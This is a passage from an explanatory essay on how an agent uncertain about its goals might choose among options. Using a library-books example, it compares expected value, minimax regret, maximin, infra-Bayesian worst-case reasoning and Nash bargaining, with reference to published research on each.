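That seems right when the correct reading depends on what the council meant, because letters, budgets and minutes are evidence of that. If the council never considered the question, it is less clear what would make 30% a better answer than 40%. An agent that has to decide today also needs a probability it can work out in time, even if a better one exists.

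Minimax regret avoids this difficulty only in part. It doesn't require a probability for the copies reading, but somebody still has to decide whether the reading belongs on the list. That judgment is much coarser than a probability and easier to make, but it can affect the choice more. Regret also needs a common unit, as an average does.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Suppose a visitor tells the agent that the books are sacred, and that pulping or storing them is a million points worse than leaving them alone. If the other three readings are equally likely, an agent that maximizes expected value obeys the visitor whenever it gives the visitor's reading a probability above about one in 430,000. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the choice because the stakes it assigns are large enough.

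MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that expected value has the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, so fanaticism is no special reason to treat uncertainty about values differently. A stranger who promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet raises the same difficulty as the visitor.

Minimax regret is more easily swayed than expected value here. With the sacred reading on the list, the largest regret is a million for P and S but only 6 for L, so the agent leaves the books alone even if that reading has a probability of one in a trillion. If a different visitor promised a million points for pulping and 5 for anything else, an agent using minimax regret would pulp the books, and so would one using expected value if the promise were probable enough. An agent using maximin would ignore that promise because maximin doesn't count gains, but it would obey the first visitor.

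If every reading has the same range, the sacred reading can contribute no more than any other. At a probability of one in a million, it then has almost no effect on the expected value, and P still wins. Minimax regret, however, can't choose among P, S and L, because each is now the worst option under some reading and so has a largest regret of 1. Dropping very unlikely readings from the list would help, but the agent would need probabilities to do that. Robust satisficing resists fanaticism best, because it counts each reading once, however large its stakes.

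### The probabilities behind a worst-case choice

Worst-case rules are closely related to expected value. If the agent can choose at random among its options, and there are finitely many options and readings, a minimax choice also has the best expected value under some least favorable prior, meaning the probabilities over readings that are worst for the agent.

For minimax regret in the library example, that prior is again one half on copies, one half on access and zero on texts. The table shows each option's expected regret under this prior and some others.

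| Copies / texts / access | P | S | L | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.85 | 1.8 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |

The half-and-half prior is the worst in the table for the agent. The minimax-regret lottery between P and S also has an expected regret of 2 under that prior.

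Maximin also has a least favorable prior. It behaves as if copies were certain, because the best average the agent can then achieve is 4, from L. Any prior that puts at least 80% on copies and the rest on texts is equally unfavorable, since L scores 4 on both.

However, P, S and the lottery all tie for best under the half-and-half prior, so an agent that simply maximized expected value could pulp every book and risk a regret of 4. A choice is minimax only if its largest regret is no greater than its average regret under the prior. The lottery meets this condition because both figures are 2, but P does not, because its average regret is 2 and its largest is 4.

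If the agent can't choose at random, even this connection may fail. Suppose there are two readings and three options. The first option scores 10 on one reading and 0 on the other, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. The third has a largest regret of 6, compared with 10 for the others, so it is the minimax regret choice. But whatever probabilities the agent puts on the readings, one of the first two options has an expected score of at least 5, so an agent that maximized expected value would never choose the third.

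### Do the hidden probabilities discredit the rules?

A critic might say that an agent that refuses to state probabilities is still acting on absurd ones. The least favorable prior for the original list gives the texts reading zero probability, though nobody on the council thinks it impossible. The prior also changes in equally odd ways. When the councillor added the reading about the quiet old building, minimax regret switched to a lottery between P and L. The least favorable prior for the new list gives texts 4/7, building 3/7 and the other two readings zero, so the probability of copies fell from one half to zero because somebody mentioned the building. If the copies scores in the original table are doubled instead, the probability of copies falls from one half to one third, although the agent has learned nothing about the town.

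It is a mistake to treat the prior as what the agent believes, because it changes when the options or the stakes change, and a sensible belief would not. The prior describes the hardest test for the agent's options. It is useful for proving limits, such as the earlier result that no lottery in the library can have a largest expected regret below 2.

The prior also shows how much the agent gives up by being cautious. If its probabilities are equal, the lottery has an expected regret of 1.78, compared with 1.33 for pulping, so it gives up 0.44 points on average. If the texts reading has a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, the lottery gives up 1.07 points. Someone who trusts these probabilities has little reason to choose the lottery. Its advantage is that it limits expected regret whichever reading is correct, which matters to someone who suspects that the probabilities are badly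 wrong.

Programmers can use the relationship to find worst-case policies. Eysenbach and colleagues set up a game in which one player chooses a policy to raise the average reward and the other chooses a prior over reward functions to lower it. A simpler method repeatedly switches to the best policy for whichever reward function is currently worst, but it can cycle forever. In the library, if the agent plans to pulp, the copies reading is worst, so it switches to leaving the books alone. The texts reading is then worst, so it goes back to pulping. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the cycle by making each player respond to the average of the other's past moves.

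They tested this on a simulated point that had to cross a plane with nine zones between the start and the goal. Each of the 18 reward functions gave a bonus or a penalty of 10 for entering one of the zones. Their method soon found a policy with a high worst-case reward, while the simpler method never settled. The least favorable prior put most of its penalties on the corner and center zones, like a barricade. Both methods failed when a car, which was harder to steer, replaced the point. Their procedure finishes by training the best policy for the prior it has found. In a case like the library, where two options tie at that prior, this last step could pick the wrong one.

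Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) studied ties directly in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows its reward function but has to learn how its world works, and nature picks the worst prior over possible worlds. They use regret because, as with the unreachable cheese, nature could otherwise pick worlds in which every reward is zero. When there are finitely many policies, at least two tie at the worst prior, and the minimax policy is a mixture of them.

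They found that the worst prior often doesn't give every possibility equal weight. In a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, with future winnings discounted by a factor of 0.9, the worst prior put somewhat more weight on very good and very bad machines than a uniform prior does. It also changed with the discount factor and the number of machines. Assuming equal probabilities therefore can't replace planning for the worst case.

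In tests with 16 possible worlds, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. It was built to minimize worst-case regret, so it had to do at least as well, but the size of the gap is informative. In a harder test with infinitely many possible worlds, the policy could be computed only approximately and without a guarantee. Of three policies compared under six priors, the minimax policy held up best overall. These results support minimax policies for agents that distrust their prior about the world. They don't show that an agent should plan this way when it is uncertain about its goal.

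### Worst cases over incomplete models

Some researchers defend worst-case reasoning by arguing that no agent can hold a complete model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy has developed this idea under the name infra-Bayesianism. The usual Bayesian method starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, and it works well if one of them is true or nearly true. But the world is far more complicated than the agent and may contain other agents just as complicated, so the true hypothesis is too large to be on the list.

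An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, it can specify that two switches are always in opposite positions without giving any probability that the first one is on. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions. The agent scores an act by its lowest expected value over the set, and it can learn which hypotheses hold without a full description of anything.

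Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, apply this to an agent that chooses repeatedly. One of their examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects it handles quite well with fixed probabilities. It can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions, partly because people may react to what it did before. In each round, nature may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows.

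Their agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of the most that any act is guaranteed under the true hypothesis. Regret in the library table instead compares an option with the best one under each reading. They chose the weaker benchmark because the best act in hindsight can be exponentially hard to match in long tasks. For worlds with a limited number of states and actions, they prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

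This defense concerns uncertainty about facts. Appel and Kosoy assume a known reward function, and the agent calculates its reward after every round. The library agent has a short list of simple readings, but it can't determine from its observations which one to use, and a larger computer wouldn't help. The argument applies to readings only where the correct reading is itself a complicated fact, such as what the council would decide after a year of debate. The agent might know that the council would never accept a burned library but have no probabilities for the council's other possible decisions. That is an incomplete hypothesis about the council, and worst-case reasoning over it is defensible for the reasons Kosoy gives, though the agent still needs some evidence of the council's views before it can learn.

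### Letting the readings bargain

The agent could also treat its readings as parties to a negotiation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored this idea for moral theories, using the bargaining theory that John Nash began. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

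Suppose that, if the talks fail, each reading gets its worst score in the library table. These are 0 for copies, 4 for texts and 5 for access. The gains are:

| Option | Copies | Texts | Access | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: scan and pulp | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| S: scan and store | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| L: leave all as it is | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent stores the books. If it can randomize, the best lottery gives a 31% chance of pulping them and a 69% chance of storing them, which is close to the minimax-regret lottery. Multiplying the copies scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. Bargaining therefore needs no common unit, which is its main advantage over both regret and expected value. It is also less open to fanaticism, because a reading gets no extra influence from having enormous stakes.

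The weakness of this approach is that its result depends on the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. If the town then keeps the library as it is, any change can only make things worse under the copies reading, which rules out both P and S, as it did when a maximin agent took L as its zero. If failure instead means picking a reading at random and taking the best option under it, the best lottery pulps the books about half the time. Nothing in the readings determines which of these points is right.

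The result of bargaining also depends on the number of parties. If the copies reading appears twice, the best choice becomes S with certainty. The agent could correct for this by weighting each reading by its probability, but then it needs probabilities again. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining less prone to fanaticism than maximizing expected value, but tentatively concluded that expected value was better overall.

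The result can also depend on how many decisions are considered together. Suppose the town keeps the library as it is unless a change raises the score on all three readings. Storing the books changes the scores by −1 for copies, 4 for texts and 2 for access, so it fails. Suppose the agent could also spend part of the scanning budget on repairing the bindings, which would change the scores by 3, −1 and −1, so that fails too. But if the agent proposes both together, and the changes add up, the scores rise by 2, 3 and 1, and the package passes.
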